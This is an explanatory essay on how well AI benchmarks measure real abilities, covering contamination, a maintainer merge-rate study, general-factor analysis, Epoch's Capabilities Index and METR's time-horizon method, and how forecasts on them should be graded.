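Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 that researchers should measure several traits, each by several methods, since two tests can agree just because they share a method. This happens with AI benchmarks too. In one study, a shared response and scoring format predicted the similarity of two benchmarks' rankings about twice as strongly as a shared intended concept did (0.275 against 0.138).

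A benchmark has criterion validity if its scores agree with a separate outcome people care about, measured at the same time or later. For a programming benchmark, that outcome could be whether a software project's maintainers would accept an AI system's changes. Evidence of such agreement is the most useful for judging a forecast about the real world, but it is expensive to collect.

Benchmark designers often provide little evidence that their benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers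 whose authors only suggested that their design better captured users' intentions. The review may also have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and when two experts coded the same papers, their agreement was only moderate.

### Right about the score, wrong about the ability

Suppose a benchmark accepts a share *s* of a system's answers. Of the accepted answers, a share *m* would satisfy someone who actually needed the work, and so would a share *f* of the rejected ones. The share of answers that are really good is then

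$$q = s\,m + (1-s)\,f$$

A benchmark forecast predicts a score, which can differ from the share of tasks a model is really able to do. If a forecaster predicts 60% and the model scores 60%, her forecast of the score is exactly right. But suppose the model is really able to do 5% of the tasks it fails. If it is also able to do 90% of the tasks it passes, its ability covers 56% of all tasks. If it is able to do only 40% of the tasks it passes, that figure falls to 26%. The score alone doesn't show which is true. A forecaster who gets the score wrong may also still be right about the ability, because she may misjudge how many passes reflect it and the two errors can cancel.

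### How scores can rise faster than abilities

A model that has trained on a benchmark's items may remember some of the answers. One check is to write new items of the same difficulty and see whether the score falls. Suppose the model has memorised a random share *c* of the old items and solves the others at its true rate *a*:

$$s = c + (1-c)\,a \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{s-a}{1-a}$$

If a model scores 90% on the old items and 80% on the new ones, *c* is 0.1/0.2, or 50%. A drop of only ten points could therefore mean that the model had memorised half the benchmark, because it would have solved most of those items anyway. Bean and colleagues report significant drops on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, and conclude that contamination has probably contributed to rising GSM8K scores. OpenAI found more direct evidence in its 2026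 audit of SWE-bench Verified, where models could reproduce some of the original fixes.

A benchmark can become a poor measure even if nobody trains on its items. Developers try many methods and keep those that raise a closely watched score, so their methods become increasingly suited to that particular test. A small-scale example is the ARC-AGI-3 harness that helped Opus 4.6 enormously on one new game and not at all on another. Developers can also choose which results to show. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that selective reporting distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena. Pimpale and colleagues used Chatbot Arena ratings as a step in their forecasts, so distorted ratings could have affected their predictions for other benchmarks.

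Developers work hardest on well-known benchmarks, so a forecaster may predict a score correctly by judging how much effort developers will put into the benchmark, without knowing much about the capability it is meant to measure.

A system can answer some benchmark items correctly without the ability they are meant to test. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly, and a biased model that reads carefully can still answer correctly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with an average difference in correlation of 0.15 (95% interval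 0.07 to 0.23). Better reasoning alone could therefore make a forecast that models will become less biased look right. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the software problems in such benchmarks came from long exchanges between programmers. The benchmark turns each exchange into a fixed description and a set of tests, and a system gets credit if its code passes the tests. In a real project, someone also has to be willing to accept and maintain the code.

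### Would the maintainers accept the code?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared test results with the judgement of four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program's code, and merging it means accepting the change. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether an AI system or a person had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and said they would merge only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI merge rates by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would get 50%.

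Even after this adjustment, the merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score on average, with a standard error of 2.7. About 56% of the AI attempts passed the tests, so the adjusted merge rate was about 32%. Some of the rejected changes had poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's style, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem. Overly strict tests don't explain the gap. METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected, but maintainers who reviewed a sample of these, covering 27 problems, found a valid fix for only one.

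This is strong evidence against taking a score of 60% to mean that AI can resolve 60% of such problems without further help. It is weaker evidence about the limits of the models, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after a reviewer objects. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the shortcomings. The study also covered only 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, used one harness, and tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

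### From more code to more software

A forecaster might use programming benchmarks to predict how much more software people will produce with AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied this question using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site. It compared developers' activity before and after they adopted AI tools with that of similar developers. The number of commits, or saved sets of code changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents included and 180% with autonomous agents as well.

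The increase was much smaller at later stages of the work. According to Demirer and colleagues, commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Four large app marketplaces had moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

Their explanation is that people still have to do some of the work, and this limits the total. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard production formula with that elasticity shows how strong the limit can be. If AI effort *A* and human effort *H* have equal weight and both start at 1, then

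$$\text{output} = \left(\tfrac12 A^{-3} + \tfrac12 H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If *A* rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, while *H* stays at 1, output is 1.24. However high *A* rises, output never exceeds 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but the example shows how a large gain in one part of the work can produce a modest gain overall.

These results are consistent with an AI system writing code as well as its benchmark score suggests but having little effect on releases, because people still have to decide what to build, test it and find users. Releases may also take longer to increase than commits. But if the original forecast was about how much software people would ship, a correct benchmark score was not enough to confirm it. Similarly, an earlier METR study found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down in early 2025, when the best models could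 complete 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

### Predicting performance on professional work

More realistic test questions might give scores that better reflect performance on real work. Wan and colleagues tested this by generating questions for 43 occupations and checking how well the scores predicted results on GDPval, whose tasks came from people in those occupations. Across ten models, the average rank correlation was 0.67. In most comparisons, the occupation-specific benchmarks predicted GDPval results at least as well as general capability benchmarks, although only seven of nine comparisons were statistically significant.

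A correlation of 0.67 is useful but leaves plenty of room for error. With ten models, the 95% interval for a single occupation would run from about 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces this uncertainty less than 43 independent samples would, because the same ten models appear in all of them. GDPval is itself a benchmark, so the result shows that a cheap test can partly predict an expensive one, but not whether either predicts wages, output or employment. Wan and colleagues estimate that their questions cost less than $1,000 to produce and GDPval's more than $500,000. There is also a dispute over whether economic benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that two standard tests gave opposite answers.

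Evidence from outside the benchmark goes out of date quickly. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined thousands of academic evaluations and found that the median paper tested a model 10.45 ECI points behind the best one available at the time, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among papers that stated when they ran their tests, the median gap was 3.52 points. About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The fair comparison is between the benchmark score and the real-world performance of the same model, so it would be unfair to reject a forecast about this year's models because of a field study of last year's.

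### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

An imperfect benchmark can still test a forecast about the pace of progress if its score stays proportional to the capability that was forecast. If maintainers always merged the same share of the changes that pass the tests, for example, a doubling of the score would mean a doubling of the mergeable changes. Testing a forecast of the merge rate itself would require converting the score first.

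This reply depends on whether the relation between score and ability is stable, and METR provides some data on this. The table shows the average gap between the test score and the merge rate, and how much the gap widened each year. All figures except those in the last row include the adjustment for human changes.

| Sample | Average gap (points) | Widening per year (points) | Standard error of the widening |
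|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Only models that set records | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Only the scikit-learn project | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Only the Sphinx project | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |

The gap appears in every sample, but it widened quickly in one project and seems to have narrowed in another. METR calls the overall trend only weak evidence that progress is slower by the maintainers' standard.

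The gap can widen even if the relation is stable. The models' test scores rose by about 28 points a year. If maintainers had always merged the same share of passing changes, that rise alone would have widened the gap by about 12 points a year. METR's estimate of 9.6 is close to that. On average, then, the data fit a stable ratio fairly well and are consistent with the defender's reply, although five models are too few to rule out a substantial drift.

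The relation looks less stable from one model to the next. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of changes that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the merge rate hardly changed because many of the extra passes had poor code quality. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number rose only from 60 to 63, but code quality improved. GPT-5 passed 61, nearly as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially weaker. So a record score may mean something different when a different developer's model sets it.

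A backtest would be a better check of stability. Researchers would fit the relation between the benchmark score and the outside criterion on several generations of models from different developers, then use it to predict the criterion for newer models before anyone measured it. If the errors were small and fell in both directions, the benchmark would be a reasonable substitute. If the predictions were consistently too high, scores would be rising faster than the ability. Repeating the check would be especially important after a benchmark became famous or a new training method appeared, since the relation is most likely to break then.

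Desai and colleagues did a similar check on the relations between benchmarks. They split their models into 27 released before October 2024 and 26 released after, and found that their main results held in both groups. This gives some support for using one benchmark in place of another, but it doesn't show that either benchmark has a stable relation to real work.

Forecasting organisers could include a small check of this kind in the resolution rule. For example, they could pay maintainers to review 100 randomly chosen changes that the record-holding system wrote and that passed the tests. If the maintainers would merge about half, the standard error would be 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a merge rate of 50% from one of 70%. Organisers could also ask forecasters to predict the merge rate alongside the benchmark score, so that anyone who expected the two to diverge could say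 so in advance.

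## Whether one index can represent many abilities

Any single benchmark may be contaminated, faulty or too narrow, so some forecasters predict an index that combines many of them. The errors of individual tests then partly cancel, and the index can keep rising after individual tests saturate. But an index can also rise because one ability improved while another did not. How much this matters depends on how closely the abilities improve together.

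### When models that do well on one test do well on others

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that people differ in a single general ability. AI models show the same pattern, more strongly. Zhu studied a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models under one harness. On 6 July 2026 the leaderboard had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study for 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting). Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

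A small invented example shows what researchers do with such correlations. Suppose many models have taken two mathematics tests and two software tests:

| | Maths A | Maths B | Software A | Software B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Maths B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Software A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Software B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |

If we rescale each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, the four tests have a total variance of 4. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The table is symmetrical, so the weights are equal, at ½ each, and the variance of the sum is

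$$1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 3.3$$

This first component therefore accounts for 3.3/4, or 82.5%, of the variation. The next component adds the maths scores and subtracts the software scores. Its variance is 1 + 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.5, or 12.5% of the total. The remaining 5% comes from differences between tests of the same subject.

An index based on the first component doesn't distinguish strength in maths from strength in software. A model that is one standard deviation above average on both maths tests and average on both software tests scores 1 on the index, and a model with the opposite profile also scores 1. The second component separates them, with scores of 1 and −1.

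Factor analysis identifies hidden abilities that could have produced the correlations. It separates the variance that a test shares with other tests from the variance unique to that test, such as noise. In the example, a general ability could account for 0.7 of each test's variance, a subject-specific ability for 0.2, and noise for 0.1. Tests of different subjects would then have a correlation of 0.7, because they share only the general part, and tests of the same subject would have a correlation of 0.9. The general ability would account for 0.7/0.9, or 78%, of the shared variance.

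But the same table is also consistent with models having no general ability, only a maths ability and a software ability with a correlation of 0.78. A general factor is a good summary of the correlations, but finding one doesn't prove that a single ability causes them.

Researchers also need a rule for how many factors to keep. One common rule keeps only components with more variance than a single test, which has a variance of 1. Parallel analysis keeps a component only if it has more variance than the matching component in random data of the same size. Both rules would keep just one component in the example, even though the difference between maths and software is real. So a finding that one factor is enough may only mean that the others are small.

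### How the ECI works

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a regularly updated version of a scale that Ho and colleagues introduced in 2025. Their formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big) \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when *C* equals *D*. The slope α describes how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is lower when the items vary more in difficulty.

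The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every *C* and *D* would leave all the predicted scores the same, and so would doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale to WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is

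$$\sigma(1 \times (1.60 - 0)) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.60}} = 83.2\%$$

GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65 and a predicted WinoGrande score of 93.4%, 10 points above GPT-4's. The gap is small because WinoGrande is too easy for both models. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 6% and GPT-5 would score 61%.

The basic formula does not account for guessing. Every WinoGrande item has two possible answers, so a system that guesses at random scores about 50%. Based on this test alone, the formula would give that system a capability of 0 instead of something far lower.

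Comparing models that have never taken the same test requires another model whose scores link their tests. Suppose an old model scores 73.1% on an easy test with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts its capability at 1. A middle model scores 88.1% on the same test, so its capability is 2. The middle model also scores 26.9% on a hard test. If that test also has a slope of 1, its difficulty must be 3. A new model scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability is 3, two units above the old model.

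This result depends on the slope of the hard test, which a single linking model can't determine. With a slope of 2 instead of 1, the hard test's difficulty and the new model's capability would both be 2.5, and the new model's lead over the old model would shrink from 2 units to 1.5. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

This left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, and others from outside sources that often used different harnesses for different models. A computer then searched for the values of *C*, *D* and α that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones, with a mild penalty for extreme values. The fit did not use release dates or training compute.

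Anyone who builds such an index must also choose which benchmarks to include. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the 38 benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, although the questions would be the same.

### How far one number goes

In Zhu's data, the first principal component accounts for 79.4% of the total variance (9.53 out of 12). Other studies have also found one dominant dimension. Kearns found a factor that accounts for 72% of the shared variance in 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports a first component with 90% of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks. He also cites an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which found 66%, and gives 40 to 60% as typical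 of human mental tests. These figures are not directly comparable, because some are shares of the total variance and others of the shared variance, and each study used different tests.

A large first component is of little use to forecasters unless it can predict something. Zhu tested this on four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, such as GDPval. For each one, Zhu hid the scores of some models and predicted them from each model's average on the other eleven benchmarks. This simple average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, which makes it a very good starting point for estimating roughly how a model will do on a test it hasn't taken.

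Ho and colleagues' formula also reproduces most scores fairly well. It explains an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. But Ho and colleagues used those scores in fitting the formula, so this is an easier test than predicting new ones.

Their strongest evidence comes from METR's time horizons, which are not among the 38 benchmarks and measure the length of task a model can complete half the time. They fitted a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variance (R² = 0.85). The median R² for individual benchmarks was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a high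 R² is easy to get with so few.

An R² of 0.85 would be more impressive if the models had all been released at the same time. Capability and time horizon both rise steeply from older models to newer ones, and any two quantities that rise this way will be highly correlated. The result shows that the index can roughly predict time horizon across model generations, but it is much weaker evidence that the index can identify which of two models released in the same month has the longer time horizon.

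### What the average leaves out

If one number were enough to predict a model's benchmark scores, the prediction errors would look random, but Ho and colleagues found patterns in them. On SWE-bench Verified, their formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, in which a model works out where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

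Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found the same pattern in 2025, in a principal component analysis of nearly the same data. According to Ho and colleagues, his first component corresponded roughly to general capability. He called the second "Claudiness", and it was high for models that were good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics. It is the maths-versus-software component of the invented table. The name may stop fitting, since recent Claude models have nearly closed the gap in mathematics. A forecaster who had treated Claudiness as a permanent trait would have expected that gap to remain.

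Zhu measured how much the missing dimensions matter for prediction by predicting models' scores on a benchmark in two ways, from the average of the other benchmarks and from three factors extracted from them. To keep the test fair, Zhu re-estimated the factors each time without the models being predicted.

| Prediction method | Change in squared error from using three factors |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression (linear) | −0.037 |
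| Elastic net (linear) | −0.036 |
| Random forest (trees) | +0.23 |
| Gradient boosting (trees) | +0.18 |

The three factors improved predictions from ridge regression, a linear method that predicts a score from a weighted sum. The share of variance explained rose from 77% to 81%, and the 95% interval for the improvement in squared error ran from 0.019 to 0.055, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the three factors made predictions much worse on all four work-like benchmarks with tree methods, which predict a score from a series of yes-or-no splits.

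The linear result deserves more weight, because linear methods gave more accurate predictions with either input. Tree-based methods need a lot of data, and there were only 96 configurations. But the reversal means extra dimensions help only if the forecaster has enough data and a suitable method. Someone with scores for a dozen models would probably do better with the average.

Under ridge regression, the three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so the improvement wasn't limited to the work-like ones. Parallel analysis, the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, kept only one factor, so the work-like benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own. The second component had a variance of 0.91, while a random dataset of the same size can produce one of 1.57. The two standard tests gave opposite results for the same benchmarks because, with 96 models, a modest dimension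 can be too small to pass parallel analysis but large enough to improve predictions.

Other researchers have found more factors. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in 27 tasks and another that found eight in 44 benchmarks, and Kearns kept five for his 19 tasks. The count depends heavily on the sample and on the rule for deciding how many factors to keep, so none of these results establishes how many abilities AI models have.

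### How much of the general factor is the calendar

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and this alone could produce a large general factor. Zhu found that a model's release date explains about half of the variance in its score on the first factor (an R² of 0.505). Zhu then subtracted from each score the part that the release date predicts and repeated the factor analysis, to test whether a model that is good at one thing for its age is also good at others.

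When Zhu subtracted the effect of date, the first factor's share of the shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points. Date probably explains part of the general factor, but not all of it. Subtracting it also removes real progress, since newer models are in fact more capable.

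Model size also accounts for some of the correlation between tasks in Kearns's data, which come from a leaderboard of public models. Size had an R² of 0.474 with the dominant factor, and controlling for it reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns also built a statistical model that includes size, and its largest factor had only 41% of the shared variance instead of 72%. But Kearns had also converted the scores to a log-odds scale, and this conversion explains the fall, because the largest factor had 41% on that scale even without size in the model. Zhu at first attributed the fall to size and used it to set a threshold of 15 points for the effect of release date.

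So the choice of scale had split one dominant factor into two large ones. In Zhu's data, converting percentages to log-odds instead raised the first factor's share to 91.8%. A forecaster therefore needs to know the scale, models and period behind a claim that "one factor explains 72% of performance".

The period the models come from affects the correlation between tests because general ability tends to vary more over a longer period. This statistical effect is not specific to AI. Suppose a model's score on each test is its general ability plus an independent part with a standard deviation of 1. If general ability has a standard deviation of 3 across several years of models, the correlation between two tests is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If it has a standard deviation of only 1 among models from the same six months, the correlation is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, even though the abilities are related in the same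 way.

This makes it hard to interpret Krakauer's claim that the general factor has risen and fallen. He divided the history of language models into four periods and ran a separate analysis of four benchmarks in each.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

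Krakauer connects the fall to models trained to reason at length, which improved most on difficult mathematics and science. That is plausible, but the last figure comes from only four models. With four models, at most three components can have any variance, so the first would account for at least 33% of it even if the tests had nothing in common. The four models were also all strong, which narrows the range of ability. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time and kept the earlier ones, the first component's share stayed above 90% and ended at 93.3%. He calls the results provisional because the samples are small.

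Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores on five benchmarks. The ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative, which he takes as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one. The average is very weak evidence of this, because the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component. Once that component is removed, each model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero, and five equally variable numbers that add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4, whatever the tests measure.

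MATH and GPQA Diamond were still positively correlated (0.59), as were the school mathematics test GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval (0.53), but GSM8K and GPQA Diamond were strongly negatively correlated (−0.80). This suggests that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate, though 19 models are too few to establish it.

### Abilities that rose together can part

Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary are highly correlated because both increase with age, but vocabulary lessons don't make a child taller. Correlations between AI benchmarks likewise describe how models have differed so far, and they depend on what developers did. Most developers made their models larger and trained them on more text, which improved nearly all abilities. If developers put most of their effort into mathematics next year, mathematical ability could improve much faster than the rest.

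Past correlations would give little warning that two abilities had stopped improving together. Suppose five yearly models improve equally in maths and software, with abilities of (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5). The correlation is exactly 1. The sixth model then makes three years' worth of progress in maths and none in software, reaching (8, 5). The correlation across all six models is still 0.90, and the first component still explains 95% of the variance. Someone who checked only those figures would conclude that one number was enough to describe both abilities, even though maths had just improved without software. This is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the 93.3% in Krakauer's cumulative analysis.

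An index that weighted both abilities equally would go from 5 to 6.5. A forecaster who expected steady progress would have predicted 6, which would seem slightly too cautious, even though it was two years too low for maths and a year too high for software.

A better check is to calculate how much each developer's new models gained on each benchmark over their predecessors, and see whether the gains are correlated across benchmarks. If models that gained more than expected in mathematics also gained more than expected in software, the index would be a safer basis for forecasts. Even then, the check would cover only the training methods that developers have used so far.

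### Extrapolating the index

Benchmarks saturate within a few years, but an index can give a much longer series of results to extrapolate. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They extrapolated this trend to a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028.

A capability of 4.4 means little to most people, so they converted it to a time horizon using the line they had fitted earlier:

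$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

The published horizon is 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4. That is 11 weeks of work around the clock, or 48 working weeks of 40 hours, so the published figure seems to use weeks of 168 hours. The gap between 11 and 17 weeks corresponds to only 0.1 on the capability scale, because each 0.1 multiplies the horizon by 1.45. Converting an index forecast into a more familiar unit can therefore turn small errors into large ones.

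Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest, in which a forecast based on the trend up to September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date to make the test hard, since it came just before the first reasoning models, and the index did reasonably well. Looking back, they found that growth had roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year.

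That acceleration is less certain than it sounds, because the same detection method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the researchers ran it on artificial data that had none. They recommend using the method only to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

### The forecast of 169

In January 2026 Ajeya, who blogs at Planned Obsolescence, gave a median forecast of 169 for the highest ECI at the end of the year. The record at the time was 154, held by Gemini 3 Pro, and had been growing by 15.5 points a year. Continuing that trend would have given 169.5, almost exactly the forecast.

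On 11 November, Epoch AI announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. If that is still the record at the end of the year, the forecast will be 5 points too low, or about four months of progress at the old rate. A guess of no change would miss by 20 points. The forecast's skill is therefore 0.75 relative to that guess, but −0.11 relative to the trend, which was half a point closer. The forecast is respectable, but it gives no evidence that the forecaster knew anything beyond the trend. A higher record in the last seven weeks of the year would make the miss larger.

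Epoch AI has changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, but a score of 169 on the old scale may not equal 169 on the new one. A fair grader would look up Gemini 3 Pro's score under the new method and check whether the record had risen from there by more or less than the 15 points the forecast implied.

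The new method's results can also depend on technical choices, such as how it handles perfect scores (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*). A perfect score corresponds to infinite log-odds, so a method that uses log-odds has to replace it with a slightly lower score. Replacing it with 99% gives log-odds of 4.6, and replacing it with 99.9% gives 6.9. With a slope of 1, that difference of 2.3 would correspond to about four years of progress on Ho and colleagues' scale, although a model's other scores would dilute the effect. Their original method mostly avoided the problem because it compared percentages, and 99% is close to 99.9%.

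Forecasters can state a prediction relative to two named models so that moving the scale's zero or changing its unit doesn't affect it. Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in jumps from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which were 1.05 units apart. Their extrapolation to 4.4 is then 1.7 such jumps beyond GPT-5. This number could still change if Epoch AI added new benchmarks or reweighted the old ones, so forecasters should also specify in the resolution rule which set of benchmarks counts.

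The index also gives forecasts for individual benchmarks, since the formula converts any capability value into a score. Ajeya calculated that an ECI of 169 corresponds to about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. She expected about 80% because she thought progress would slow near the ceiling. But the S-curve used to calculate the 85% already flattens near the ceiling, so lowering the forecast further makes sense only if something else limits scores, such as faulty problems.

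Epoch AI later found faults in 128 of the 300 problems and corrected or removed them. If no system could have solved those problems, the highest possible score on the original version was 57%, and the forecasts of 80% and 85% could not have come true. On the corrected version, both forecasts have probably been too low since September, when GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on Tier 4. This is an inference from another test, however, and settling a bet would require a score on the first three tiers.

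If an ECI of 154 corresponds to the FrontierMath record of 40.7% at the end of 2025, and an ECI of 169 to a score of 85%, the log-odds of the score rise by 0.14 per ECI point. At that rate, an ECI of 174 would correspond to about 92%. A 5-point miss on the index would therefore mean a miss of 7 percentage points on FrontierMath, and a smaller one on a benchmark closer to saturation.

Ajeya used the same approach for Tier 4 and every other unsaturated benchmark in the index, using the score implied by the ECI as her median. This is efficient, but the predictions all depend on the same index forecast and the same formula, so they count as little more than one prediction.

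### Choosing between an index and a profile

One number is enough for a forecast about the overall pace of progress, such as how much better the best models will be in two years than they are now. Models released years apart differ so much in general capability that their particular strengths hardly affect the comparison. An index is also a sensible way to estimate a missing score or make a first forecast for a new benchmark with few results. Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating a benchmark's own results may be better if it has plenty of them or measures something on which developers differ.

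Zhu's results give a rough idea of the error. When the average of the other benchmarks was used to predict a work-like one, the typical miss was 0.47 standard deviations, or about 9 points on a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. An error of that size hardly matters for a forecast that scores will rise from 20% to 70%, but it matters a great deal for a forecast that one developer's next model will beat another's by 5 points.

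Forecasts about which developer will lead need separate predictions for software, mathematics, vision and any other relevant ability. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four to five months of progress. When models are that close, their specialisations can easily determine which is better for a given purpose. Zhu makes a similar point about buyers, who usually choose among models available at the same time and so gain little from an index that mostly separates new models from old ones.

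A profile is also necessary when success depends on the weakest ability. Suppose a job requires a system to write software, read diagrams and keep track of a long conversation. If the index rises because the system got better at writing software, it may be no closer to doing the job. Forecasts about a particular danger, such as hacking, need a profile too, because a high score in that one area is enough to cause concern and averaging it with other scores would hide it. For an ability that none of the benchmarks covers, such as unloading a dishwasher, forecasting from the index requires assuming that it will improve as fast as the abilities they do cover.

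Forecasters can predict both the overall level of ability and the differences between abilities. In the invented table, two numbers per model capture 95% of the variation, one for the overall level and one for the difference between maths and software. A forecaster could predict that the overall level will rise by 15 points and that maths will gain 5 points more than software. If only the first prediction is right, readers will know that the forecaster predicted the general pace of progress correctly but not how it would differ between maths and software.

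## Task length as a single measure of capability

Like the ECI, METR's time horizon is a single number, but it is measured in minutes or hours of human work. METR expects a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours to succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon correlates closely with general capability across generations of models. Forecasts in hours are easy to understand but have become hard to check, because the best models can now do most of METR's tasks.

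### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. In one of the shortest, which takes people 3 seconds, the model has to say which of four files is a shell script. Another asks for a program that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and one of the longest asks the model to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours). The procedure has four steps:

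1. Skilled programmers and other specialists do the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours. If it has no usable times for a task, a researcher estimates the length.
2. The AI model attempts each task about eight times. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure, and tasks with a graded score have a pass mark based on human performance.
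3. METR fits an S-curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

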